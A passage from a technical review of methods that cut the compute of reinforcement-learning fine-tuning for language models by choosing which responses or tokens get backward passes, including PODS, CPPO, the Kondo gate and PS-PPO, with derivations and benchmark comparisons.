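| 4 | 78.8% | 3.27 | 77.2% | 2.62 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 4.89 | 75.2% | 3.51 |
| 1 | 78.2% | 8.32 | 72.8% | 4.05 |

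Most of CPPO's 8.32-fold speed-up comes from larger batches rather than from skipping backward passes. After pruning, CPPO fills the freed GPU memory with responses to additional questions, so each step covers more questions and a pass over the data takes fewer steps. Lin and colleagues measured the two effects separately for the MATH run that kept eight responses. Pruning alone made it 1.23 times faster, and refilling the memory raised this to 1.65. If halving the number of responses saves 19% of the time, removing all of them could save only about 37%, for a speed-up of 1.6. Any speed-up beyond that in the MATH columns has to come from larger batches, as most of DASH's saving did.

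The choice of responses doesn't seem to matter much either. When Lin and colleagues dropped half the responses on GSM8K, keeping the largest advantages gave 77.7% accuracy and keeping a random half gave 77.0%. That is a difference of nine answers on a test of 1,319 problems, so this experiment barely distinguishes keeping the largest advantages from random selection. Dropping the largest advantages did worse than random selection, with 74.2%. PODS kept a smaller share of the responses and showed a clearer advantage over random selection.

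### Why a rare success counts for more

Goel and Li (2026), in *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, derived a rule for right-or-wrong rewards from the statistics of the gradient. Suppose that the policy solves a problem with probability p. Training aims to increase p, so the ideal update follows the gradient ∇p. Averaged over many rollouts, the gradient of a response's log-probability is

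$$\frac{\nabla p}{p}\ \text{for successes}, \qquad -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\ \text{for failures}$$

Both averages are multiples of ∇p, and the rarer outcome has the average that is larger in magnitude. At a success rate of 10%, the average is 10∇p for successes and about −1.1∇p for failures, so the signal in a success is nine times as strong. Goel and Li assume that the noise around these averages is the same for successes and failures, because most tokens in a response have little to do with whether it succeeds. Averaging over n rollouts improves the signal-to-noise ratio only by a factor of √n, so it takes 9², or 81, failures to provide as clear a signal as one success.

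Their measure, sample leverage, is (1 − p)/p for a success and p/(1 − p) for a failure, which equals the square of the rollout's GRPO advantage. It averages 1 over a group. In 100 rollouts with ten successes, each success has a leverage of 9 and each failure 0.11, so the successes account for 90% of the total. At a 90% success rate, the ten failures account for 90%.

The training rule keeps the smallest set of rollouts that accounts for a chosen share of the group's leverage. Like CPPO, it uses advantages computed from the full group. Goel and Li tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with asynchronous training on eight B200 GPUs. Every run with the rule matched or beat the ordinary runs on held-out problems in the same time. However, Goel and Li do not give a figure for the overall speed-up, and they attribute the differences between some of the runs largely to chance.

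Part of the gain probably came from dividing the GPUs better between training and generation. In the ordinary runs, three training GPUs were too many and had to wait for rollouts, while two were too few. Cutting the training load let two GPUs, or even one, keep up, which left the others free to generate. A larger experiment on five machines also favoured the rule, but Goel and Li say they had given the baseline too few training GPUs.

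The assumption of equal noise may not hold, and relying on a few rollouts can be risky. If one response in 32 succeeds, it carries 97% of the leverage, so if the checker accepted a wrong answer, nearly the whole update for that prompt would reinforce a mistake. Selecting supervised examples by their loss has the same problem when labels are wrong.

### Keeping only the best responses

Xu and colleagues compared four rules for choosing responses: the max-variance rule, a max-reward rule that keeps the responses with the highest rewards, random choice, and a percentile rule that spaces its picks evenly from the lowest reward to the highest. Max-variance did best throughout training. They found that ignoring the low-reward responses can seriously harm performance, which they attribute to the missing negative feedback.

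There is a more mechanical cause as well, which is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that 8 of 32 responses are correct and the trainer keeps 8:

| Rule | Responses kept | Advantages used in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Max-variance (PODS) | 4 correct, 4 wrong | 1 and −1 |
| Random, typical draw | 2 correct, 6 wrong | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| Largest advantages (CPPO) | 8 correct | 1.73 |
| Leverage, 75% of the total | 8 correct | 1.73 |
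| Max-reward, recomputed advantages | 8 correct | 0 |

CPPO, sample leverage and the max-reward rule all keep the same eight responses here. Under the max-reward rule, the model learns nothing from them, because the advantages are recomputed within the kept set and equal rewards make them all zero. (The rewards in Xu and colleagues' experiments also gave credit for formatting, so some differences would have remained, though not necessarily useful ones.) On an easy prompt with 24 of the 32 responses correct, CPPO and sample leverage would keep the eight incorrect responses, while the max-reward rule would still keep correct ones.

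Other experiments suggest that the harm depends on how a method uses the successes. When Lin and colleagues kept the half of each group with the highest rewards and left the advantages unchanged, accuracy was 76.8%, almost the same as with a random half. Dropping the highest-reward half instead gave the worst result, 73.3%. Cui and colleagues tested RAFT, which uses supervised training on successful responses only. It matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.0% against 32.6%) but scored much lower on a 7-billion-parameter model (34.8% against 47.5%).

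Goel and Li's formulas also show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, selecting responses changes the size of a prompt's contribution to the update but not its expected direction, because correct and incorrect responses both point the update along ∇p on average. With enough responses of each kind, a prompt with a 10% success rate contributes 1.67 times as much under PODS as under plain GRPO, while one with a 50% success rate contributes the same. PODS therefore gives more weight than plain GRPO does to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

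This reassurance about direction doesn't apply to a reward model's graded scores. Goel and Li point out that dropping responses according to a graded reward biases the gradient, and they leave that case open. PODS and CPPO can use graded scores without modification, but both favour responses with extreme scores. A response may have an extreme score because it is unusually good or bad, or because the reward model scored it wrongly, so training mainly on extremes would probably include more wrongly scored responses than choosing at random.

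## Screening by advantage and surprise: the Kondo gate

PODS and CPPO choose whole responses by their rewards, which can't be used to separate the tokens within a response. The log-probabilities already computed during generation differ from token to token, so they can be used for this. Osband's Kondo gate, named after the tidying expert Marie Kondo, multiplies each sample's advantage by a measure of how unlikely the action was, and runs a backward pass only for samples that score well. A sample here is one action with its own gradient term, such as a single token.

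### Delight

The score comes from a method that skips nothing. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, defines an action's surprisal as its negative log-probability under the current policy, and its delight as advantage times surprisal:

$$\chi_t = A_t \cdot \big(-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big)$$

Surprisal is 4.61 for an action with probability 0.01 and 0.11 for one with probability 0.9. Delight is therefore large for an unlikely success, strongly negative for an unlikely failure, and close to zero for a likely action.

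The Delightful Policy Gradient (DG) multiplies each gradient term by σ(χ/η), where σ is the logistic function and η is a temperature, set to 1 in the experiments. An action with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.91 if its advantage is 0.5 and 0.09 if its advantage is −0.5. For an action with probability 0.9, the two weights are 0.51 and 0.49. The rationale is that making a rare failure rarer gains little, because the policy already avoids it, while making a rare success more common changes what the policy does and produces more such successes to learn from.

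These weights change the average direction of the update as well as its noise. Suppose rewards are 1 or 0, the baseline is zero, and the policy gives the correct answer to a prompt with probability p. Ordinary policy gradient weights that prompt in proportion to p, so prompts the policy already solves dominate the update. Supervised training would weight all prompts equally. DG's weight is p/(1 + p), which reduces the ratio of weights between a prompt solved 99% of the time and one solved 10% of the time from 9.9 to 5.5. DG is thus a biased estimator of the policy gradient by design, and Osband leaves open whether it converges in general.

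### Deriving the gate

DG still computes every backward pass. The Kondo gate turns the weight into a probability of computing one. Suppose that a backward pass has a price λ, in the same units as delight. For each sample, the gate chooses the probability w that maximises

$$\chi w - \lambda w + \eta H(w), \qquad H(w) = -w\log w - (1-w)\log(1-w)$$

The first term is the expected learning value and the second the expected cost. The third is the entropy of the decision, which is greatest at w = ½ and so favours probabilities away from 0 and 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

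$$\chi - \lambda + \eta \log\frac{1-w}{w} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\chi - \lambda}{\eta}\right)$$

The expression is strictly concave in w, so this is its only maximum. The trainer then runs the backward pass with probability w.

Suppose two successful actions each have an advantage of 0.5, and the gate has a price of 1 and a temperature of 0.5. The first action had probability 0.01, so its delight is 2.30 and its gate probability is σ((2.30 − 1)/0.5) = σ(2.6), or about 0.93. The second had probability 0.9, so its delight is 0.05 and its gate probability is about 0.13. The table also shows the matching failures.

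| Advantage | Probability of the action | Delight | Chance of a backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 13% |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 11% |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.1% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the gate becomes a hard threshold that keeps every sample with delight above λ. At a very high temperature, each sample has about a 50% chance of being kept, which amounts to ordinary policy gradient on a random half of the batch.

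The derivation determines the shape of the gate but assumes that delight measures learning value. It also omits the importance-sampling correction that Katharopoulos and Fleuret used. With that correction, the update would on average equal the ordinary policy gradient, whose direction DG is meant to improve on.

Because price and temperature are in units of delight, their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) advises keeping advantages around 1 in size, since doubling every reward doubles every delight. If the rewards in the example were ten times larger, the common success would pass 28% of the time instead of 13%. A reward model's scores have no natural scale, so an RLHF pipeline would have to normalise them first.

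### Fixed price and fixed fraction

With a fixed price, the number of backward passes varies from batch to batch. The main case is a price of zero with a hard threshold. Surprisal then has no effect on which samples pass the gate, because multiplying the advantage by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The zero-price gate is therefore policy gradient without the samples at or below the baseline.

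For right-or-wrong rewards, this keeps a share p of the responses to a prompt that the policy solves with probability p. It therefore skips the most backward passes on hard prompts, and fewer as the policy improves. At a 90% success rate, it skips only a tenth of them.

The fixed-fraction version instead sets the price so that a chosen share of the batch gets through. In a batch of 100 with a kept fraction of 3%, the three samples with the most delight get a backward pass. This makes the amount of backward compute predictable, and the reward scale no longer matters, while surprisal does affect which samples are kept. But the quota doesn't adjust to the number of useful samples. If only 1% of a batch succeeded, a 3% quota would also admit failures, starting with those whose delight is closest to zero.

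The quota is exact only with a hard threshold. If the trainer instead decides at random which samples to keep, with a temperature of 1, a sample one unit below the threshold has a 27% chance of passing, and the trainer could keep far more than 3% of a batch with closely spaced scores.

### Guessing digits

Osband first tested the gate on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units guessed the digit in each image, and its only feedback was whether the guess was right. Each run had 10,000 steps of 100 images, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

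When the gate kept 3% of backward passes, the network learned almost as well per step as with full DG, and both beat ordinary policy gradient. The run used about 30,000 backward passes instead of a million. Reaching a given error took roughly a hundredth as many backward passes with the gate as with policy gradient. Skipping 97% of them explains a factor of 33, and the remaining factor of about three comes from learning more per step.

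Osband then varied the kept fraction from 1% to 100%, tuning the learning rate for each. Every setting eventually reached an error of about 0.5%. At 1%, a 10,000-step run back-propagates about 10,000 guesses, fewer than there are training images. Late in training, the gate mostly kept images that the network classified correctly but without full confidence. It skipped those the network classified confidently, whether correctly or not.

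To estimate total compute, Osband used a simple model in which each forward pass takes 1 unit and each backward pass takes r units. With r at 4, the gate reached a 5% test error with a sixth of policy gradient's compute, while full DG needed about half. If that comparison used the 3% gate, skipping backward passes accounts for a factor of 4.5 by reducing compute per sample from 5 units to 1.12, and better learning accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

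The sixfold figure depends heavily on the assumed ratio. A ratio of 4 makes 80% of the original work skippable. In RLHF, generation can't be skipped either, so the same 97% cut gives a speed-up of at most 1.66 times even in the most update-heavy of Cheng and colleagues' runs, not counting any gain from better learning.

### Screening with an approximate forward pass

The gate needs only an estimate of delight, so Osband suggests computing it with a method that takes less compute than a full forward pass, such as running a low-precision copy of the model or a smaller model trained to imitate it, or reusing stored values from an earlier pass. Only the samples that pass the gate would go through the full model. The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them.

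To test how accurate the estimate must be, Osband added random noise in experiments on MNIST. DG tolerated noise in delight about half as large as delight's normal spread, and noise in the network's output scores with a standard deviation of up to about 1. The gate got worse at lower noise levels in both tests, as one would expect, since DG only gives a misjudged sample the wrong weight, while the gate drops it.

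Random noise is probably also an easier test than the errors of a real approximation. A small model's errors would tend to fall on the same kinds of sample every time, so the policy might never train on them. Nothing checks the samples that the gate rejects, whereas in speculative decoding the large model checks every drafted token, so a poor draft wastes time without changing the output.

In synchronous RLHF, a screening pass that uses less compute would save little on the first update for each batch, because generation has already produced the log-probabilities. It would be more useful when rollouts are out of date, because delight depends on the current policy, and Osband recomputed it when testing with old rollouts. On MNIST, with guesses from a policy 1,000 steps behind, DG reached an error of about 2%, while ordinary policy gradient reached about 8%, even with exact importance weights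 to correct for the delay. A trainer could avoid the extra forward pass by reusing the old policy's probabilities, but this result would not support choosing samples that way.

### Reversing a sequence

The only test with a transformer used a three-layer model with about 100,000 parameters. The policy had to reverse a sequence of tokens, and the reward was the share of tokens it got right before its first mistake. Each step used ten responses to each of ten prompts, with the prompt's mean reward as the baseline, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

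On sequences of ten tokens with two possible symbols, Osband found that both versions of the gate learned about as well per step as full DG. All three had less than a tenth of the error of the policy-optimisation methods policy gradient, PPO and PMPO. In a second experiment, Osband measured the longest sequence each method could solve, counting a length as solved once the average reward passed 0.75. The test stopped at 30 tokens, and the 3% gate reached about 29 and full DG about 27.

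With larger vocabularies, the 3% quota was too strict, while the zero-price gate performed about as well as DG. Osband therefore considers a price of zero the safer default when the difficulty is unknown. But a zero-price gate does not use surprisal. It is policy gradient with the below-average samples removed, so its success is not really evidence for delight.

Osband acknowledges that these savings are measured in gradient terms, which is not the same as measuring time. At length 30, a batch of 100 responses has 3,000 tokens. A 3% quota keeps 90 of them, which could be spread over 90 different responses. Each kept token needs a backward pass through the text before it, so nearly every response might still need a backward pass. Osband warns that just masking the loss of the other tokens won't bring a proportional speed-up.

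### What the bandit results prove

Osband explains these results with a bandit, the simplest reinforcement learning problem, in which the policy chooses once among K actions. The policy chooses the one correct action with probability p and earns a reward of 1 for it. The other actions earn nothing, and the policy is equally likely to choose any of them.

In this setting, the gradient from a correct sample points in the same direction as the true policy gradient. When p is small, the gradient from a wrong sample is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, because it mainly steers the policy away from one wrong action among many. A zero-price gate keeps only the correct samples. Osband proves that the gated update points in the true gradient's direction whenever the batch contains at least one correct sample, and that a batch of B samples needs pB backward passes on average.

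Ordinary policy gradient needs on the order of 1/p² samples to average out the perpendicular noise, or 10,000 when p is 0.01. The gate can work with one success, but a 95% chance of getting one at p = 0.01 requires about 300 samples. The gate therefore reduces backward passes far more than generation.

The comparison also depends on the baseline, which the proof assumes is not close to zero. With 300 samples at p = 0.01 and a large number of wrong actions, a baseline of 0.5 gives each failure an advantage of −0.5, and the update's cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.33 (1 is perfect alignment). GRPO's baseline would be about 0.01 in the same setting, so each failure would have an advantage of −0.01, and the cosine would be above 0.99 without any gate. When successes are rare, GRPO's baseline already removes most of the noise that the gate is meant to remove.

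*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) proves that the zero-price rule converges to the best policy if the trainer knows the exact average gradient and every action in every situation has its own parameter. Language models share parameters across situations, and Mei and Osband give an example in which sharing breaks the result.

In the example, a policy either acts or abstains in two equally common situations. One parameter controls both, so it acts with the same probability p in each. Acting earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in the other, and abstaining earns nothing. The best policy never acts, and ordinary policy gradient finds it. Under the zero-price gate, the average update is proportional to

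$$p(1-p)(1-11p)$$

which is zero at p = 1/11. The policy settles there and loses about 4.1 per episode. The gate discards every sample in which the policy acts and loses 100. It does keep the samples in which the policy abstains in the harmful situation, but the push from those fades faster than the push towards acting as p falls. DG with a temperature of 1 gets stuck in the same way, at about 0.116.

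Mei and Osband regard this as a limit of the theorem, not a reason to avoid DG. To support this, they trained an MNIST network for up to 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image, then switched to reinforcement learning. DG recovered to about the same error however long the bad training had lasted, while policy gradient did worse after longer bad training.

Still, the example resembles a real concern in RLHF, where a harmful answer may be rare and heavily penalised but depend on the same weights as useful behaviour. Osband also notes that rare catastrophic failures may be worth learning from, and suggests a gate based on the size of delight regardless of sign. Such a gate would keep these failures but would also let some noise back in.

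### Why multiply instead of add

If a score adds advantage and surprisal instead of multiplying them, as delight does, enough surprisal can rank a wrong action above the correct one. Suppose there are ten actions, and the correct one has probability 0.5 while each wrong one has probability 0.056. With a baseline of 0.5, the correct action has an advantage of 0.5 and a surprisal of 0.69, while a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5 and a surprisal of 2.89. With a weight of one half on each quantity, the correct action scores 0.60 and the wrong one 1.20, so the trainer would run the backward pass on the wrong action. Delight ranks them correctly, at 0.35 for the correct action and −1.45 for the wrong one.

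Osband proves that a sum ranks the correct action first only if the weight on surprisal stays below

$$\frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad L = \log\frac{p(K-1)}{1-p}$$

whenever the policy does better than chance. The limit is 0.31 in this example and falls to 0.08 with 50,000 actions, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary. On MNIST, the sum indeed failed once the weight on surprisal passed about 0.3. Surprisal alone failed as well.

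The proof shows that delight is a better score than a sum, but not that it is better than advantage alone, which also ranks every success above every failure. The MNIST experiments can't show this either when they use their main baseline, the probability p of the correct digit. With that baseline, a correct guess has an advantage of 1 − p and a delight of −(1 − p) log p. Both fall as p rises, so they rank the correct guesses in the same order. A hard 3% gate therefore picks the same images with either score, as long as at least 3% of the batch is correct. Surprisal can change the choice when samples share an advantage, as the tokens of a GRPO response do.

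### When a lucky draw looks like a discovery

The gate fails when a poor action occasionally yields a large reward. Osband's example is a choice between a safe option that always pays $1 and a slot machine that pays $50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The slot machine pays $0.50 on average, so the best policy never plays it.

Suppose the policy plays it 1% of the time. The baseline is then $0.995. A win has an advantage of 49 and a surprisal of 4.6, so its delight is about 226. A loss has a delight of about −4.6. A zero-price gate trains on the wins and skips the losses. Ordinary policy gradient uses both, and the losses outweigh the wins.

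How bad this gets is easy to work out for average updates with an exact baseline. If q is the probability of playing the slot machine, policy gradient changes the preference for it in proportion to −0.5q(1 − q), which is always negative. The zero-price gate changes it in proportion to

$$q(1-q)(0.49 - 0.495\,q)$$

This is positive until q reaches about 0.99. The gate would therefore train the policy to play the slot machine almost every time and earn about half of what it could.

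In the general result, Osband compares the noise in the poor action's reward with the gap between its average reward and the best action's. If the noise is a third of the gap, a rarely chosen poor action beats the baseline about once in 700 tries. If the noise is ten times the gap, as here, and normally distributed, the action beats the baseline 46% of the time. Surprisal worsens the problem for a gate that ranks samples, because each lucky draw has more delight when the policy chooses the action less often.

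The same pattern appeared on MNIST when Osband added noise to the reward only for guesses of 0. DG did better than policy gradient while the noise had a standard deviation below 1. Near 1, DG collapsed, while policy gradient declined gradually. With equal noise on all ten digits, both methods declined together.

No score based on one reward and one probability can separate a lucky draw from a good action. Separating them requires repeated trials of the same action or a learned estimate of its expected reward. Sampling a group of responses doesn't provide such trials, because long responses rarely repeat. A reward model that occasionally gives an unusual answer far too high a score could cause the same failure. Osband didn't test for this, and acknowledges the lack of preference-based rewards as one of the paper's limitations.

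### Training only on successes

When rewards are right-or-wrong and the price is zero, the gate drops every wrong response, yet Xu and colleagues found that ignoring low-reward responses can seriously harm training. The two results come from quite different set-ups, though they seem to conflict.

Unlike PODS, the Kondo gate doesn't recompute advantages after selection, so its successes keep their positive values. Failures can also be more informative for a language model than in Osband's bandit, which has one correct action that a success reveals completely. A language model can reach a correct answer in many ways, and a failed response may expose a common mistake that no success reveals.

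As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested delight or the Kondo gate on a pretrained language model, and Osband names scale as the main open question. The closest evidence comes from *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method that resembles the zero-price gate. Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO) is designed to prevent training from collapsing. It keeps GRPO's group baseline but updates only on responses with positive advantage.

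They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for up to 600 steps, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions that require combining several documents. WAPO stayed stable in every setting, while DAPO collapsed in several and GRPO in one. On OTT-QA, the hardest set, WAPO beat the next-best stable method by 9.9% with Qwen3-4B and 3.2% with Gemma3-4B. On mathematics it was roughly level with the others, after a slower start in some runs. Success on one test did not always carry over to another. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the Qwen model trained with GRPO scored 45.1%, and the one trained with WAPO scored 38.4% in one of the paper's tables and 36.4% in another.

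So dropping failures need not harm a language model, at least at this size and with checkable answers. How a method weights the successes also matters. WAPO outperformed two other success-only methods, PSR and RAFT++. RAFT++ gives every successful response equal weight regardless of length, and its answers often shrank to just the final result. This may help explain why the related method RAFT did poorly on the larger model in Cui and colleagues' comparison.

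The evidence is less encouraging for a gate that keeps only the few tokens with the most delight. In a separate experiment, YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on one type of token at a time. They called a token a peak if its probability was at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens at that position, and a valley otherwise. Valley tokens in successful responses are roughly the ones with high delight. When the model trained on those alone, training soon collapsed and the output became increasingly random.

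Suppose, for example, that three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy produces the least likely one in a successful response. To first order, a small policy-gradient step on the model's output scores changes the three probabilities in proportion to −0.144, +0.018 and +0.126. The middle token also becomes more likely, even though the policy didn't produce it. The distribution gets flatter, and repeating this at many positions makes the policy more random.

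Training only on peak tokens in successful responses was stable but soon stopped improving. Training on both peak and common tokens did about as well as DAPO, apparently because the common tokens counteract the flattening. A gate with a price of zero keeps both kinds, while a strict quota or a high price removes mostly common tokens.

Training only on rare tokens in failed responses also tended to raise the reward at first, before the model became overconfident and repetitive. DG gives these samples almost no weight, on the assumption that little is left to learn from them.

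Valley tokens match high delight only approximately, since a token can be unlikely and still count as a peak if all its alternatives are just as unlikely. Token-level delight is also questionable in long responses because, as Osband points out, a surprising token in a successful response may have had nothing to do with the success. An unusual synonym gets as much delight as an equally unlikely step that solved the problem. Osband suggests that scoring longer passages or whole responses may suit language models better. That would need a new definition of surprisal, because total surprisal grows with length and would favour long answers.

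## Back-propagating through only part of a response

Training on only some tokens is much easier than saving computation that way. The trainer can leave a whole response out of the update without affecting the others, because each one runs through the model separately. Within a response, each token depends on the ones before it, so skipping a few in the middle removes almost no work. The methods that save time keep an unbroken stretch from the start of the response and cut off the rest.

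### Why masking saves so little

The loss for a response is a sum with one term per token, and masking sets some of those terms to zero. The policy computes the probability of token 900 by attending to the 899 tokens before it, so the gradient of that token's term flows back through all of those positions. Masking token 500 removes that token's term from the loss, but the gradient from token 900 still passes through position 500.

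Suppose the trainer keeps 200 tokens of a 1,000-token response. The table shows the number of operations for a model with N parameters, excluding attention and the prompt.

| Tokens kept | What the trainer runs | Forward | Backward | Share of a full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | The whole response | 2,000N | 4,000N | 100% |
| 200 scattered at random | The whole response, 800 tokens masked | 2,000N | 4,000N | 100% |
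| 200 scattered at random | Everything up to the last kept token | 1,992N | 3,984N | 99.6% |
| The first 200 | The whole response, 800 tokens masked | 2,000N | 4,000N | 100% |
| The first 200 | Only those 200 | 400N | 800N | 20% |

The trainer can cut the response after token 200 in the last row because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Nothing after token 200 affects the first 200 probabilities, so the gradient is the same whether the trainer masks the later tokens or never loads them. When the 200 tokens are scattered at random, the last one falls at about position 996 on average, which leaves almost nothing to cut. Cutting also saves a smaller share of the compute when there is a prompt, because the trainer must still process it. With a 200-token prompt, the update in the last row takes a third of the compute of a full update instead of a fifth.

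Masking could save a little computation if the software skipped the output layer and most of the top transformer layer at masked positions. In that top layer, later tokens need only the masked positions' keys and values. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, doing this at 800 of the 1,000 positions would remove about 8% of the arithmetic.

In line with the count, masking a random half of the tokens did not speed up the update for Qwen3-8B in *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The update took 312.4 seconds per step with masking and 311.5 without, and peak memory stayed at about 48 GB. The paper's summary of the methods nevertheless lists backward-pass savings as a benefit of random masking. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) reports the same problem outside reinforcement learning, and its method therefore drops whole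 training samples. The Kondo gate's 3% quota on tokens also has this problem.

### Training on the uncertain tokens

Masking could still be worthwhile if the policy learns more from the tokens that remain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, chose tokens by entropy, which measures how undecided the policy is at a position:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token j at position t. In over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics, half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" were common among the high-entropy tokens, where the reasoning could go in several directions. Low-entropy tokens mostly finished a word or an expression.

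Wang and colleagues then trained with DAPO, masking all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen3 base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Mean length, all tokens | Mean length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| 14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| 32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

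The largest model gained 7.7 points on AIME 2024, about two more problems out of 30, and 11.0 points on AIME 2025, about three more. The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained only on the other 80% of tokens than with ordinary training.

Unlike screening by delight, this rule selects positions by their entropy, which doesn't depend on which token the policy drew there or whether the response succeeded. That may explain why training stayed stable with this rule but collapsed when YSS and colleagues used only unlikely tokens from successful responses.

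However, the method probably increases total compute. Masking doesn't make the update any faster, and the trained models wrote responses 24% to 61% longer, which take more compute to generate.

### Choosing tokens by position

*Token-Efficient RL for LLM Reasoning* (Lee and Tong, 2025) proposes S-GRPO, which back-propagates through the first α tokens of a response and then picks later ones at random until it has k. Lee and Tong trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with low-rank adapters on responses of up to 300 tokens. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, S-GRPO raised accuracy from 45.0% to 70.3%, while GRPO on all tokens raised it to 46.7%. On three-digit multiplication, S-GRPO raised accuracy from 3.9% to 22.9%, and full GRPO raised it to 4.4%.

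Much of those gaps comes from a weak baseline. GRPO normally improves a model on problems this simple, and Lee and Tong warn that their version may have overfitted or needed more tuning. They counted the tokens in the loss but did not measure time or memory. By that count, S-GRPO used 46% as many tokens as GRPO on SVAMP and 31% as many on multiplication. Its best SVAMP setting had α and k both at 100, which amounts to training on the first 100 tokens, so the trainer could have saved computation by cutting off everything after them.

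*Well Begun, Half Done* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains on the first 15% of each response and raises the share to 35% as progress stalls. To judge a beginning, the policy writes eight continuations from it, and the reward is the number of correct answers among those and the original response. The paper reports better accuracy than GRPO and DAPO on five benchmarks. But this method, too, could have used much less compute. The paper describes masking the later tokens, and cutting them off would have given the same gradient.

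### Cutting at random without bias

With a fixed cut, the policy never trains on the end of a response, which is a serious drawback. When Sang and colleagues kept only the first half of every response, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% on MATH, against 76.8% with full responses, and 19.0% on AIME 2024, against 25.7%.

Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, avoid the bias by drawing the cutoff at random. Their method, prefix-sampling PPO, uses a group baseline like GRPO's. An update has five steps:

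1. The policy generates K responses to a prompt, and the trainer scores them in full and computes their advantages.
2. For each position t, the trainer sets a probability $\xi_t$ that the token there survives the cut. These probabilities never rise from one position to the next.
3. It draws a separate cutoff H for each response, so that H is at least t with probability $\xi_t$.
4. It runs the forward and backward passes over the first H tokens only.
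5. It divides each surviving token's gradient term by $\xi_t$.

The gradient estimate is therefore

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{H_k}\frac{g_{k,t}}{\xi_t}$$

where $g_{k,t}$ is the advantage of response k times the gradient of its log-probability at token t. A token with $\xi_t = 0.25$ survives a quarter of the time and counts four times as much when it does. On average its contribution is $\xi_t \times g_{k,t}/\xi_t = g_{k,t}$, the same as without the cut. This is the correction that Katharopoulos and Fleuret used for whole examples, and it works for any cutoff distribution in which every token has some chance of surviving.

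The proof covers only the average gradient, but training also depends on how noisy the gradient is. Adam divides its steps by the gradient's recent size, and many trainers shrink any gradient above a set limit. Two methods with the same average gradient can therefore produce different models.

### Choosing where to cut

Reweighting adds noise, and the amount depends on the survival probabilities. Ignoring correlations between tokens, Hwang and Kim approximate the added variance as

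$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} w_t\left(\frac{1}{\xi_t}-1\right)$$

where $w_t$ is the average squared size of the gradient term at position t. They minimise this for a fixed budget B, the expected number of tokens kept per response, which equals the sum of the $\xi_t$. Without any other constraint, the best $\xi_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_t}$.

That answer may give a later token a higher probability than an earlier one, which is impossible when the trainer keeps a prefix. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm fixes this by merging neighbouring positions that are in the wrong order and giving them the same probability. For example, suppose four tokens have weights of 9, 1, 4 and 1, and the budget is two tokens. The square-root rule gives probabilities of 0.86, 0.29, 0.57 and 0.29. The second and third are out of order, so the algorithm averages their weights to 2.5, and the probabilities become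 0.84, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.28.

Hwang and Kim estimate $w_t$ as a product of two factors. The first is the squared size of the gradient at the output layer's weights, which needs only the forward pass:

$$\gamma_t = \lVert h_t\rVert^2\left(1 - 2p_t(o_t) + \sum_j p_{t,j}^2\right)$$

$h_t$ is the model's last internal vector at that position, and $p_t(o_t)$ is the probability of the token it produced. The bracketed term is the square of the output-gradient size that Katharopoulos and Fleuret used, so it is close to zero when the policy was almost certain to produce the token. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this estimate correlated strongly with the full gradient's size.

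The second factor estimates how uncertain the reward still is at position t. The trainer averages the next-token probabilities over the successful responses, does the same for the failures, and compares the two averages. If they differ greatly, the text so far presumably indicates whether the response will succeed, and the position gets a low weight.

With only eight responses per prompt, this second estimate must be rough. By the middle of a long solution, the eight responses will usually be worded differently, so their next-token probabilities will differ whether or not the outcome is settled, and the estimate could fall too early. Bad estimates make the gradient noisier but don't bias it.

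### What PS-PPO saves

Hwang and Kim trained two models on the harder problems in MATH, using eight A100 GPUs and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They set the budget to 128 tokens. The table shows the time per update, excluding generation, and the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Setting cutoffs | Forward | Backward | Whole update | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B accuracy |
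|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | – | 21.2% | 32.9% |
| DAPO | – | 1.11 s | 2.10 s | 3.23 s | 26.0% | 37.4% |
| DAPO, top 20% by entropy | – | 1.12 s | 2.12 s | 3.25 s | 25.9% | 37.5% |
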